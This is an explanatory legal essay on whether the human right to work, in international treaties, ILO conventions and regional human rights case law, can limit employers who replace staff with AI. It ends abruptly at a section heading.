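# Whether a right to work can legally constrain the deployment of AI

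## What does a "right to work" mean, and which company decisions could it reach?

The right to work is the human right to the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen or accepted work. It appears in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, a UN treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, the European Social Charter, and the constitutions of countries including Italy, India, Japan and Brazil. In *Thinking the future of work through the history of right to work*, the philosopher Pablo Scotto (2020) argues that although the right is widely recognized, there is little agreement about its content, and the institutions meant to guarantee it are weak.

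When a company decides that software can do its staff's work, the staff or their union may hope that the right to work gives a court grounds to stop the company, slow it down or make it pay. Whether it does depends on which right they mean (several share the name), whom that right binds, and which of the company's decisions they want to challenge.

### Five rights with one name

In its most ambitious sense, a right to work means that the state must provide a job to anyone who has none. French socialists of the 1840s meant this, and the preamble to France's 1946 constitution, which gives everyone the right to obtain employment, has similar wording. A clerk with this right who lost her job to a machine could ask the government for another job, but she could not ask for her old one back, because her claim would be against the state and not her former employer.

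International law contains a more modest right to the *opportunity* to work, set out mainly in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a UN treaty. In *General Comment No. 18* (2006), its guide to that article, the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights warned against reading it as an absolute and unconditional right to obtain employment. States must aim at full employment, keep the labour market open to everyone without discrimination, and run services that help people find vacancies, but these duties don't entitle anyone to a particular job.

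A third right protects workers from unfair dismissal. The Committee treats this as part of the right to work and refers to a 1982 convention of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards. Under the convention, an employer needs a valid reason to dismiss a worker, who can seek redress if there was none. In practice, most of the protection comes from national labour law. An employer who has a valid reason and follows a proper procedure may still dismiss workers, so much depends on whether a machine's ability to do the job counts as a valid reason.

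A right to work can also mean the freedom to choose an occupation, so that nobody may force a person into a job or arbitrarily shut her out of a trade. Scotto finds that the French economist and minister Turgot used "right to work" in roughly this sense in 1776 to argue against the guilds, which controlled entry to the skilled trades. This freedom offers a displaced worker very little, because a translator whose clients have all switched to AI is still free to be a translator. If anything, the argument against the guilds now suits employers better, because it is closely related to the freedom to conduct a business, which is the employer's right to organise an enterprise.

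The last meaning, which causes the most confusion, is specific to the United States, where "right-to-work" laws concern union fees. Federal law lets a union and an employer agree that every employee the union represents must pay dues, or at least a share of them, to keep the job. In states that ban such agreements, each worker decides whether to pay, but the union must still represent everyone, according to the National Labor Relations Board's *Union dues*. The National Right to Work Foundation (2026), which campaigns for these bans, counts 24 states without one, which leaves 26 with one. These laws don't guarantee anyone a job or protect anyone from dismissal. At most, they affect AI deployment indirectly, by reducing the money a union has when it bargains over new technology.

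Scotto points out that in the United Kingdom, "right to work" usually means only permission to work, that is, the legal capacity to sign an employment contract.

### From the Paris workshops to the Universal Declaration

The demand for a guaranteed job became famous in Paris. On 25 February 1848, just after a revolution had brought down the monarchy, armed workers interrupted a session of the provisional government to demand the right to work. Influenced by Louis Blanc, a socialist member, the government issued a decree that guaranteed work for every citizen.

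Blanc had proposed "social workshops", cooperatives that would start with state money and gradually finance themselves. His colleagues gave him a commission with no executive power and instead set up "national workshops", in which, according to Scotto, the state employed the poor under military discipline for low wages. The scheme worked while fewer than 6,000 people needed jobs. Beyond that number, men walked from site to site, found no vacancy, and went back to the mayor's office hungry. In June the government closed the workshops, Parisian workers revolted, and the authorities harshly suppressed the revolt.

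Frederick de Luna's *Constitution of 1848* (1999) records that the draft constitution of 19 June included the right to work, and that after the insurrection the assembly replaced it with a limited state duty to aid the unemployed. Two disputes from that debate continue today. Some opponents, including Tocqueville, accepted public charity but rejected a right to work. Blanc thought this absurd. He argued that a person with a right to live has a right to the means of living, which is work. The opponents also all saw the right as a threat to property. They had a point, because if everyone has a right to a job, the state must either hire people itself or tell owners what to do with their businesses.

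President Franklin Roosevelt revived the idea in an annual message to Congress (*The Economic Bill of Rights*, 1944). He listed rights that would give Americans economic security, including the right to a "useful and remunerative job" in industry, trade, farming or mining. He wanted Congress to legislate towards these aims rather than proposing a constitutional amendment. Congress did not take up the package, which "quickly died" (Milestone Documents, *"Second Bill of Rights" Message to Congress*).

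Four years later his widow, Eleanor Roosevelt, chaired the UN commission that drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The General Assembly adopted it on 10 December 1948. Article 23 begins with everyone's right to work, to choose a job freely, to have "just and favourable" working conditions and to be protected against unemployment. It also covers equal pay, fair remuneration and trade unions. The last of these needed defending. The Eleanor Roosevelt Papers Project, in *Developing Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights*, recounts how some delegates saw no need to single out unions, and how she replied that unions, unlike other associations, had only recently won acceptance. (So the article that proclaims a right to work also proclaims a right to join a union, which makes the American use of the phrase odder still.)

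Governments could vote for the same words because they understood them differently. In *The Struggle for Human Rights*, Eleanor Roosevelt (1948) gave "the right to work" as her best example of a phrase with two meanings. She said that in the Soviet Union it meant the state assigned workers to tasks, while for Americans it meant the freedom to choose a job or not to work at all. She added that people could demand that their government not let them starve. She also told the General Assembly that the Declaration was not a treaty, and that in her government's view its economic rights did not oblige governments to secure them by direct action. Binding obligations came later, with the Covenant, which the Assembly adopted in 1966.

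### The legal vocabulary

A right is *justiciable* if a court can decide a claim about it and enforce the decision. A labour tribunal can decide a clerk's claim that she was dismissed without a valid reason, but it almost certainly could not order full employment at the request of an unemployed man. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights encourages states to write the treaty right into domestic law so that judges can apply its core directly. Where a state has not done this, a worker may have a right in international law but no court at home that can enforce it.

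*Progressive realisation* is the treaty duty to move towards full enjoyment of a right as resources allow. A poor state may open job centres in its cities first and reach the countryside years later, but it must keep making progress. Some duties apply at once, including the ban on discrimination. The treaty also carries a presumption against going backwards, which lawyers call *non-retrogression*. The Committee's example is a state that repeals its legislation against unlawful dismissal.

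Human rights lawyers sort a state's duties into three kinds. All three apply to the right to work, and the differences between them matter a good deal for AI:

- The duty to *respect* means that the state must not itself interfere with the right. A government that bars an ethnic minority from public employment breaches it.
- The duty to *protect* means that the state must stop others from interfering. A parliament that leaves private employers free to dismiss people for no reason at all breaches it.
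- The duty to *fulfil* means that the state must take positive steps. A government that offers no vocational training to people whose trades are disappearing breaches it.

A private company's decision to replace its staff falls mainly under the state's duty to protect, which requires the state to regulate third parties such as companies. The Committee considers a state in breach if it fails to regulate corporations to prevent them from violating other people's right to work. This does not make every layoff a violation, because the Committee is concerned with *unfair* loss of work. It also leaves each state some discretion over how to meet its duty.

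A right has *horizontal effect* if it binds private parties as well as the state. If a constitutional right to work had full horizontal effect, a laid-off translator could sue her publisher directly under the constitution. The Committee says explicitly that the Covenant does not bind private enterprises, although it also says they have "responsibilities" and a role in job creation. A treaty right therefore normally reaches an employer indirectly. The state accepts the duty, the legislature passes a labour law, and a worker sues under that law. National constitutions can allow a more direct claim, and judges sometimes take a middle course by interpreting an ordinary labour statute in light of the constitutional right.

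### Three points at which law can act

Replacing people with AI involves several decisions, and different rules apply to each. The *deployment decision* is the employer's choice to start using an AI system. The *dismissal decision* is the choice to end a worker's contract, which may come months later or never. The last decisions concern the terms on which displaced workers leave, such as notice, severance pay, retraining and any claim to be rehired.

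Suppose an insurer with 200 claims handlers buys an AI system that can read a claim, check it against the policy and pay it, but a court suspends the system because the insurer failed to consult its staff first. The suspension temporarily protects the handlers from being replaced by the software, but the insurer can still send their work to a contractor abroad, merge two offices, or cut jobs because premiums have fallen.

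Suppose instead that the system goes live and a court forbids the dismissals. All 200 handlers keep their contracts and have less to do. The insurer stops recruiting, people retire or resign, and ten years later the department might have 30 people without anyone having been dismissed. The people who would have applied for the vacated jobs have lost an opportunity to work, which is what the treaty right is about, but they have no contract to sue on. Dismissal law also doesn't reach a new rival that opens with AI and no claims handlers.

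The law can also leave both decisions to the insurer but require it to pay severance to workers it dismisses. This can prevent replacements that would save little money, but it does little to stop those that would save a lot. In a hypothetical case, a handler costs 50,000 a year and the software that does her work costs 10,000, so replacing her saves the insurer 40,000 a year. If the law required severance of one year's pay, the insurer would recover that payment in fifteen months and would probably go ahead. If the software cost 45,000, recovering the same payment would take ten years, and the insurer might well keep her.

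So the three points are legally separate but financially connected. A firm that cannot dismiss anyone has less reason to buy the system, unless it wants the system for speed or accuracy. The connection is weak, though, and a worker who wins at one point has not necessarily won at the others.

The five meanings also apply at different points. The right against unfair dismissal applies directly to the dismissal decision and often to the terms of leaving, but not to whether the insurer may switch the system on. The right to the opportunity to work could justify a legislature in acting at any of the three points, but does not require it to act. A right to be given a job would not constrain the insurer if the state fulfilled it by hiring the handlers itself.

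### AI that chooses whom to dismiss

Newspapers often use "fired by AI" both when AI takes over the work and when an employer cuts staff for whatever reason and uses AI to pick who goes. If the insurer lost a large contract, decided to cut 20 of its 200 handlers and had a program rank them, the program would not be doing anybody's job. The handlers' complaint would be that the ranking was unfair, perhaps because it marked people down for sick leave, and that is a matter for discrimination law.

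A case against Meta is of this second type. Reuters (2026), in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you...*, reported that 26 people had sued over their layoffs, alleging that AI tools had targeted them because they had disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. In July 2026 the federal judge William Orrick declined to stop Meta from finalising the terminations. Orrick saw a basic obstacle for such plaintiffs, who "were not in the rooms where it happened" and so had little evidence of how the company had used the tools. The plaintiffs had also signed arbitration agreements, which send disputes to a private, confidential process and rule out a class action.

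These difficulties are serious, but they have little to do with the right to work as a limit on automation. Even if the 26 won completely, Meta could still lay off the same number of people from a different list. Both kinds of case can arise in one layoff, as when an insurer automates most of its claims department and then uses a program to choose the few handlers who stay. A handler who lost her job might have a discrimination claim about the choice, but she would need a separate argument, from labour law or the right to work, to challenge the automation itself.

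## What do human rights treaties require of states when machines displace workers?

Article 23 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes both the right to work and "protection against unemployment", but the Declaration is not a treaty. The binding text is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), which entered into force on 3 January 1976. It does not mention automation, so any argument that it restricts automation has to rely on its general wording and on how the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights has interpreted it.

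### The wording of the Covenant

In Article 6(1), states recognise the right to work, which includes everyone's "opportunity to gain his living by work which he freely chooses or accepts", and promise to take "appropriate steps" to safeguard it. Under Article 6(2), these steps include vocational guidance, training programmes, and policies aimed at steady development and full and productive employment. States must pursue these aims while safeguarding the individual's fundamental political and economic freedoms, which rules out conscripting people into jobs. An employers' federation would probably argue that this condition also protects the freedom to run a business, although it refers to individuals, not companies.

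Article 2(1) requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources", by all appropriate means and particularly by legislation, to realise the right fully over time. A rise in unemployment is therefore not a breach in itself. The Committee distinguishes states that are unable to do more from those that are unwilling, and only the unwilling ones violate Article 6. A state that cites a lack of resources must show that it used all it had.

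### General Comment No. 18 by paragraph

The Committee adopted its general comment on Article 6 in November 2005. General comments don't bind states the way a treaty does, but lawyers usually start from them. Six passages in this one bear on automation.

Under paragraph 6, nobody has an unconditional right to a job, but everyone has a right not to be *unfairly* deprived of employment. The Covenant therefore protects an insurer's claims handler against only some ways of losing her job.

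Paragraph 21 creates a presumption against retrogression. A state that deliberately reduces protection must prove that it considered all the alternatives, and that the change is justified in light of all the Covenant rights and the full use of its resources. This burden matters most for deregulation, such as weakening dismissal law to speed up the adoption of AI. A government that did this would also have to comply with paragraph 25, under which measures to make labour markets more flexible must not make work less stable. But the presumption only preserves existing protection, so it does not help where a country has no rules on automation. Nor does it cover an insurer's layoffs, because they are not a measure of the state.

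Paragraphs 26 and 27 apply most directly to displaced workers. When people can't find work for reasons beyond their control, the state must have a national employment policy with a detailed plan, run employment services, and provide training. The Committee also wants states to set up compensation for people who lose their jobs. These measures help people before or after a layoff but don't constrain the employer's decision to lay them off.

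A trade union would quote paragraph 35, on the failure to regulate corporations. But that paragraph covers only corporations that violate other people's right to work, and whether automation violates that right is the question in dispute.

Paragraph 37 gives states discretion over means but clearly obliges them to take whatever steps are necessary to protect everyone from unemployment and job insecurity as soon as possible. Government lawyers would rely on the discretion and unions on the duty.

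*Paragraph 52* confirms that the Covenant binds only states, so a worker cannot sue a company under it.

The position is a little different when the state is the employer. If a tax authority replaces its clerks with an AI system, the state's duty to respect the right to work applies directly, but the clerks would still have to show that they lost their work unfairly.

### Two ILO conventions

The Committee drew on older International Labour Organization treaties, including Convention No. 122 of 1964, which commits states to a policy of "full, productive and freely chosen employment" but does not require a particular result. Because the convention aims at work that is as productive as possible, a government could cite it to support both AI tools that raise output per worker and programmes for people those tools leave worse off. It gives little support to keeping a job that a machine does more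 cheaply.

The ILO's *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982* (No. 158) is far more concrete. Its preamble refers to serious problems arising from "economic difficulties and technological changes". Under Article 4, a valid reason for dismissal must relate to the worker's capacity, the worker's conduct, or the operational requirements of the business. Article 5 lists some reasons that are never valid, such as union membership, race or pregnancy. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include replacement by a machine. On an ordinary reading, an insurer that installs software and no longer needs its claims handlers has an operational reason to dismiss them.

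Article 9(3) requires that courts have the power to check whether the operational reason was the real one, but leaves to national law whether they may also decide that it was good enough. So a judge in one country might ask only whether the insurer really automated the claims department or used the software as a cover for getting rid of union organisers. A judge in another might also ask whether the savings justified 200 dismissals.

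Convention 158 adds a procedure for layoffs with "economic, technological, structural or similar" causes, in Articles 13 and 14. The insurer would have to:

- tell the workers' representatives in good time why it is considering layoffs, how many and which workers they would affect, and over what period;
- give them an opportunity, as early as possible, to discuss ways of averting or reducing the layoffs and of softening the effects, for instance by finding other work for people;
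- notify the public authority, with written reasons, a minimum period before the layoffs begin.

The employer must consult and must notify the authority, but it does not need agreement or permission to proceed. Countries may exempt small layoffs. Each worker is also entitled to reasonable notice or pay in its place, and then to severance pay, unemployment benefits or a mix of the two. A state with unemployment insurance can therefore comply without requiring employers to pay severance.

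Timing also limits the procedure, because the duties arise only when the employer contemplates terminations, which may be long after it has bought the system. If the insurer switches the software on in January and begins to consider layoffs in September, it owes the staff nothing under Articles 13 and 14 until September, when far fewer ways to avert the layoffs remain. If it stops recruiting instead of dismissing anyone, the procedure never starts. States may also exclude workers on fixed-term, probationary or casual contracts, who are often the easiest to replace. The convention covers only employed people, so it does not protect a freelance translator, although the Committee reads the Covenant as extending to independent work.

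Few countries have accepted these rules. The Wikipedia article *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982* lists 36 ratifications as of 2022, including Brazil, which later withdrew, leaving 35 of the ILO's 187 members. Neither the United States nor China is among them. UNHCR's country-by-country list, *ILO Convention C158*, shows Australia as a party but not Austria or Argentina. States that have ratified can leave only during a one-year window each decade. The latest window ran from 23 November 2025 to 23 November 2026, so states that stayed in are committed until 2035.

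The ILO lists the convention's status as "no conclusions", which means its review has not settled whether the text is still up to date. Employment security is among the subjects for upcoming meetings of the group that reviews ILO standards, according to *Normative Webinar* (2026), a presentation from the ILO's training centre, ITCILO. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a new treaty on platform work, which Human Rights Watch called a major step in *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). But that treaty concerns decent conditions for people who work through apps, not the loss of work to machines.

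### Could Article 6 oblige a state to restrict AI?

Michael Santoro and Brewer Stone come fairly close to this view in *AI at Work Is a Global Governance Stress Test* (2026), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. They argue that under Articles 6 and 7 of the Covenant (Article 7 covers working conditions) states "cannot passively allow automation to displace workers". But they ask states to fund retraining, guidance and job placement, and to regulate how AI systems manage staff. They also propose that employers carry out a "Labor-Rights Impact Assessment" before deployment, again after six months, and then every year. If an employer skipped it, courts would presume a disputed dismissal unlawful until the employer proved otherwise. The assessment covers AI used in hiring, evaluation, scheduling, pay, discipline, safety and termination, but it would not stop a firm from buying software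 to do the work in place of employees.

To reach a duty to restrict deployment, an advocate has to go further. The best version of the argument probably runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a right to the opportunity to earn a living by freely chosen work.
2. A state must prevent companies from impeding that right, by legislation if necessary.
3. Companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale impede it, because they remove opportunities faster than new ones appear.
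4. Governments can see this coming, so they have no excuse for waiting.
5. Training, benefits and job creation will not make up for the lost opportunities, and only limits on deployment will.
6. So the state must limit deployment.

The first two premises are close paraphrases of the treaty and the general comment, and a government would struggle to deny them.

The claim that companies *impede* the right is much harder to defend. The Committee objects to unfair deprivation of work, and it refers to Convention 158 on whether a dismissal is lawful. That convention accepts operational reasons. If one layoff with a valid reason and a proper procedure is lawful, it's hard to see why a thousand of them would be a violation. The advocate's best reply is that the harm is collective. A laid-off claims handler still has the opportunity to work if she can move to another insurer, but she may lose it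 if the whole industry has automated. Paragraph 6 supports this reply, since the Committee describes the right there as collective as well as individual.

That reply weakens the argument by shifting it from the state's duty to protect people from companies, which is fairly strict, to its duty to fulfil the right to work, which is loose. The general level of opportunity in an economy falls under the state's duty to aim at full employment, which it may realise progressively and by means it chooses.

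There is some evidence that opportunities are shrinking. Santoro and Stone cite Stanford's *AI Index* for 2026, in which employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while senior roles held up. That looks like a loss of opportunity in the treaty's sense, because a firm can shrink its junior ranks just by hiring fewer beginners. But the figure covers one age group in one occupation, and the Covenant does not guarantee that any particular occupation will survive. A government could reply that young developers can find other work, at least until similar declines appear across many fields.

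The argument from foreseeability is stronger. Areesh Siddiqui, a law student at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, argues in *AI, Unemployment, and Human Rights* (2026) that Article 6 covers foreseeable threats to work as well as losses that have already happened. She cites an ILO estimate that a quarter of global employment is potentially exposed to generative AI. Exposed jobs will not necessarily be lost, but after such estimates no government can plausibly claim that it did not foresee the risk. Still, Siddiqui thinks states are unlikely to be liable for unemployment that AI causes, because international law judges whether a state made an effort, not whether the effort worked.

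The weakest premise, at least for now, is that only limits on deployment would meet the state's obligation. Article 6(2) lists training and employment policy as means, and paragraph 37 lets the state choose among means. An advocate would need to show that no reasonable combination of other measures could work in a given country. Even if training programmes often produce disappointing results, the government could point to public hiring, wage subsidies or shorter working hours that it had not yet tried.

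If AI became able to do nearly all paid work more cheaply than people, there would be few jobs to train anyone for, and the premise would look much stronger. The government might then offer everyone an income instead. This may not satisfy the Covenant, because the Committee also values work for a person's development and "recognition within the community", which a monthly payment doesn't supply.

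A narrower claim about discrimination may have better prospects. Siddiqui also reports an ILO finding that women are 2.5 times as likely as men to be affected by generative AI. The Committee's definition of discrimination includes rules and practices that impair equal access to work, even unintentionally. If most of the workers who lost their jobs were women and the state did nothing, it could not rely on progressive realisation as a defence, because the prohibition of discrimination applies immediately. Even a successful claim would more likely lead to training aimed at women, or to checks on a system's effects before its introduction, than to a ban on the system.

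### The right to benefit from science

Article 15 of the Covenant gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications, and requires states to respect the freedom necessary for scientific research. A state that restricted AI to protect jobs would have to take this article into account, as would a court reviewing the restriction.

The weight of Article 15 depends on what the system does. If a state barred hospitals from using software that finds tumours radiologists miss, in order to protect radiologists' jobs, patients would have a serious complaint. An insurer barred from automating claims handling to save on salaries would have a much weaker one, because the right belongs to people, not firms, and its customers would lose only somewhat cheaper or faster claims. Requiring the insurer to consult its staff before switching the system on would barely affect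 the right. Article 15 protects "everyone", including the displaced claims handlers, who could argue that they have a right to some of the gains. That argument supports a tax or a compensation fund more naturally than a ban.

Article 15 does not forbid restrictions either. Article 4 of the Covenant lets states limit its rights by law, provided the limits are compatible with the nature of the right and serve solely to promote the general welfare. A carefully drafted limit on AI in some occupations might well meet these conditions. The Covenant therefore gives a legislature considerable room to restrict deployment and a human rights reason to do so, but it is very hard to read as requiring restrictions.

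### What supervision can achieve

States report regularly to the Committee, which questions a government delegation and publishes concluding observations containing criticism and recommendations. It cannot enforce the recommendations. It can also agree employment benchmarks with a state and check at the next report whether the state met them. In principle it could ask a government what share of displaced workers had found new jobs within a year, and a union or opposition party could use a bad answer against the government at home.

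In practice the system is slow and short of money. At the end of the February 2026 session the Committee's chair, Preeti Saran, reported that 21 states had never submitted their first report, 15 of them more than ten years late, and that another 49 periodic reports were overdue. The Committee reviewed four countries in that session, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026). Saran explained in the United Nations' *Closing of session* (2026) that, because of the UN's financial crisis, the Committee could not confirm the dates of its next session or start a simplified reporting procedure it had already approved.

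Individuals can complain under an Optional Protocol, a separate treaty that the General Assembly adopted on 10 December 2008. Until then, many people presumed that rights which depend on a state's resources could not be justiciable. *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, a Cambodian government booklet that reprints both treaties, says the Protocol settled that question. This overstates its effect a bit, because people can complain only against a state that has joined the Protocol, which most parties to the Covenant have not, and they must normally try the domestic courts first. The Committee then asks whether the state's steps were reasonable, bearing in mind that a range of policies might be. The state must consider the Committee's views and reply within six months, but no court enforces them. The reasonableness test is a serious obstacle to a claim that a state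 should have restricted AI, since a government with a working retraining scheme could usually meet it.

No known complaint has concerned automation. All the cases the Committee examined in September 2025 were about housing, according to UN Geneva (2025). The 42 it dealt with in February 2026, 39 of which it discontinued, were also all about housing. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, signed the Covenant in 1977 but never ratified it. It therefore has no duties under the Covenant, and American workers cannot bring complaints.

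### The Committee and AI

In its 2020 General Comment No. 25, on science and Article 15, the Committee warned that technologies such as AI could increase unemployment. It urged states to reduce the risks while spreading the benefits, but it did not ask them to hold back deployment to save jobs.

The most recent general comment from the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, No. 27, adopted in September 2025, covers the environmental side of sustainable development. Javier Surasky's *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights on AI* (2025) criticizes it for leaving out digital technology entirely, even though AI uses large amounts of energy and water and already influences who receives climate aid. The criticism seems fair, but the omission is little evidence of the Committee's views on jobs, because the comment is about the environment.

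In February 2026 the Committee held what Saran called "an initial reflection on artificial intelligence" and economic, social and cultural rights. The session record mentions it in half a sentence and gives no conclusions. At the opening, a UN official suggested as possible reading a recent report on AI and creativity by the UN's expert on cultural rights, according to UN Geneva's *Opening of the 79th Session* (2026). That report concerns artists more than workers such as claims handlers. The Committee's next general comment will be about armed conflict. The United Nations' *80th session of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* lists reports from Austria, Eswatini, Mexico and Pakistan for the following session, from 2 to 13 November 2026, and no item on AI. A general comment on AI and work is therefore probably years away, and until there is one, the 2005 text remains states'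 guide to Article 6.

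## Have regional human rights bodies enforced the right to work?

Regional human rights bodies in Europe, the Americas and Africa have enforced one part of the right to work, the protection against dismissal without a valid reason. Their cases cover whether the employer's reasons were valid and what workers can get if they were not. No regional body is known to have reviewed an employer's decision to automate. The closest case is a French complaint about the legal grounds for economic dismissal, and the unions lost on that point.

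### Capped compensation and the European Social Charter

The European Social Charter is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which has 46 members and is separate from the European Union. In Article 1, which resembles Article 6 of the UN Covenant, states promise to aim for as high and stable a level of employment as possible, and to provide free employment services and training. Article 24 is more useful to someone who has just lost a job. It allows dismissal for the same reasons as ILO Convention 158 (capacity, conduct and operational requirements) and entitles workers dismissed without such a reason to "adequate compensation or other appropriate relief". Article 29 requires employers to consult workers' representatives before collective layoffs.

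Each state chooses which articles to accept, but must take at least six of nine core ones. Article 1 is in the core group but Articles 24 and 29 are not, so a state can join the Charter without promising anything specific about dismissal. Trade unions and some other organisations can bring complaints, but individuals cannot. The European Committee of Social Rights, a group of independent experts, decides whether national law complies.

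The European Committee of Social Rights' main decisions on dismissal have concerned compensation. In 2016 it found that Finland's ceiling of 24 months' pay for unlawful dismissal breached Article 24 of the Revised European Social Charter. The Committee rejects any ceiling that can keep damages below the worker's actual loss or make them too small to deter employers. It also considers that courts should be able to order reinstatement.

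Italy's scale tied compensation to length of service alone. In 2018 the Italian Constitutional Court struck down the automatic calculation, citing Article 24 and the European Committee's reading of it, and told judges to also consider the size of the firm and the conduct of the parties. The European Committee ruled against Italy a year later. It found that Italian law neither gave workers redress in proportion to their loss nor discouraged unlawful dismissal, according to *Dismissal protection* by the European Trade Union Confederation, which supported the complaint. The clearest domestic improvement therefore came from a national court, before the Committee's decision.

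The French dispute has the fullest record. Until 2017, French law set minimum compensation of six months' pay for most dismissals without a "real and serious cause", and no maximum. A government order then introduced a scale based on length of service. Workers could receive at most one month's pay if they had served less than a year, two months' after one year, ten months' after ten years, and twenty months' after 29. The scale did not apply to discriminatory dismissals and some other serious cases.

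The government argued that the scale made the cost of a dismissal predictable, and said it had based the ceilings on the average awards of French courts. This was a weak defence, because a ceiling set at the average cuts every award that would have been above it. In *Confédération Générale du Travail Force Ouvrière (CGT-FO) v. France* (2022), the European Committee of Social Rights treated this predictability as a problem, because an employer who knows the maximum in advance can compare it with the gain from dismissing someone unlawfully, and may decide to go ahead. The Committee unanimously found a violation.

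The arithmetic supports them. The insurer's claims handler costs 50,000 a year, and a program could do her work for 10,000. If the insurer dismisses her after one year of service, before the program works, and a court finds no valid reason, her damages for the unjustified dismissal could not exceed about 8,300. The insurer would recover that within three months of switching the program on. For a handler with ten years' service, recovering the maximum would take a little over a year. But if the program already does the job and the insurer has followed the proper procedure, the dismissal probably has a valid reason, and the scale would not apply.

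France had replaced uncapped compensation for unfair dismissal with a low cap, which looks like the sort of retrogression that the UN Committee presumes unlawful. The European Trade Union Confederation raised this point, but the European Committee decided the case on the simpler ground that the sums were too small.

### What the French courts did

Some French appeal courts had already refused to apply the scale. In Bourges in 2020 and Paris in 2021, judges looked at the worker's actual losses and awarded more than it allowed. The Paris court calculated that the maximum would have covered "barely half" of the damage.

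In *Pourvoi n° 21-15.247* (2022), the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for labour disputes, then rejected the argument from the Charter. A secretary who had worked at an engineering firm since 1981 lost her job in a restructuring that cut seven posts. The appeal court held her dismissal unjustified because the firm had not properly looked for another post for her and had sent her only a table of fifteen vacancies, listed by title. It awarded her 48,000 euros, within the scale, and she asked for more under Article 24. The Cour de cassation refused because it read the Charter as a set of principles and aims that states must put into effect through further measures, supervised only through the Charter's own system of reports and complaints. A worker therefore cannot rely on the Charter against a private employer, which means that Article 24 has no horizontal effect in France.

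On the same day, the court also found the scale compatible with ILO Convention 158 and ruled out case-by-case exceptions, according to Mondaq's *Unfair dismissal green light for the Macron scale*.

The European Committee adopted its decision seven weeks before the French ruling, but the parties received it two weeks after the ruling, and the public learned of it only on 26 September, when the Council of Europe announced it in *Unlawful dismissal* (2022). *French courts will ignore EU ruling that Macron Scale violates workers' rights* (Alexander, 2022) reported that employment lawyers expected the decision to have little impact in French courts. Despite that headline, the EU had no part in the decision. In September 2023 the Committee of Ministers, which represents governments at the Council of Europe, addressed a recommendation to France on this group of complaints, the *Recommandation CM/RecChS(2023)3*.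 A recommendation puts diplomatic pressure on a government, but a dismissed worker cannot use it against her employer.

### Technological change as a ground for dismissal

The European Committee came closest to addressing automation in *Syndicat CFDT général des transports et de l'environnement de l'Aube c. France* (2023), which decided two joined complaints by branches of the CFDT, another French union confederation. The French Labour Code lists four economic grounds for dismissal: economic difficulties, technological change, a reorganisation needed to keep the firm competitive, and closure. Because technological change is a separate ground from economic difficulties, a firm that relies on it need not be losing money.

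The unions argued that the French rules were too loose because Article 24 allowed an economic dismissal only where it was indispensable to protect the firm's legitimate interests. The experts unanimously disagreed. They said Article 24 requires a balance between the employer's right to run the business as it sees fit and the protection of employees. Judges must be able to examine the facts behind an economic reason, not just points of law, and French judges can.

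The reasoning on this point does not single out technological change, so the decision is weaker authority on automation than it first appears. But anyone arguing that replacement by AI is never a valid reason would have to explain why the European Committee accepted a definition that includes it.

The CFDT also lost under Article 29. Before 2017, an employer planning economic layoffs had to ask workers whether they would accept offers of jobs abroad within the same group of companies. The 2017 reform limited the search for other jobs to France, and the European Committee left that choice to the state. But it said that consultation must start early enough for workers' representatives to propose ways of avoiding layoffs, and that merely notifying them is not enough. As under Convention 158, this duty covers the layoffs, not the earlier purchase of the software.

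### The Inter-American Court and job security

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights issues binding judgments against states under the American Convention on Human Rights. Article 26 refers to the economic and social standards in the Charter of the Organization of American States without naming a right to work, and for decades it was unclear whether anyone could win a case on it. DPLF Blog's *The justiciability of economic, social, and cultural rights under the American Convention* (2018) recounts that in 2009 the court held that the prohibition of regressive measures was justiciable but found no violation.

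The change came with the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lagos del Campo v. Peru* (2017). Alfredo Lagos del Campo had been a manual worker at Ceper-Pirelli for about thirteen years and chaired the electoral committee of a body that represented its workers. In a 1989 newspaper interview, he accused management of interfering in the workers' elections. The company dismissed him for insulting his employer, and a Peruvian labour court upheld the dismissal without weighing his role as an elected representative. He did not get his job back, received no compensation, and lost the chance of a pension.

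The judges found that Peru had violated Lagos del Campo's freedom of expression and his right to job security. They considered Article 26 on their own initiative. Neither his lawyers nor the Inter-American Commission, which had referred the case, had argued it before them, though he had complained about his right to work since 1993. ESCR-Net's *Lagos del Campo vs Peru* describes the judgment as the court's first to recognise that economic and social rights are directly enforceable under that article. Vio Grossi (2017) objected in *Partially dissenting opinion of Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi* to using Article 26 as a basis for these findings.

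The judgment requires states to regulate and monitor job security in private firms, protect workers against unjustified dismissal, remedy such dismissals through reinstatement or compensation, and give workers an effective way to complain. Job security under the judgment is not an unrestricted right to stay in a post. An employer must give sufficient reasons for a dismissal, and national authorities must check that those reasons are not arbitrary or unlawful.

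A claims handler replaced by software would gain only a little from the Lagos del Campo judgment. Lagos del Campo's employer dismissed him for what he had said, whereas hers would be cutting costs. The judges also relied on ILO Convention 158, which allows dismissal for operational reasons, although Peru had never ratified it. She would probably be entitled to have a court examine whether the insurer had really automated her work. If it had, nothing in the judgment suggests that she would win. She might also wait a long time, since Lagos del Campo won 28 years after his dismissal.

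Later judgments against Peru applied the same protection to the state's own employees. *Casa Nina* (2020) concerned a provisional prosecutor, and *Benites Cabrera* (2022) concerned staff whom Congress had dismissed in the 1990s.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights addressed new technology in Advisory Opinion 27/21, from 2021, which was mainly about trade unions and women's equality at work. The court told states to regulate work involving new technologies without giving up universal labour rights, and to protect union rights in that work, with particular attention to people who work through digital platforms. The opinion helps a union that wants to bargain over an AI system, but because it is advisory it does not settle any dispute, and it does not give unions a veto over automation.

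### Private life in Strasbourg and Article 15 in Africa

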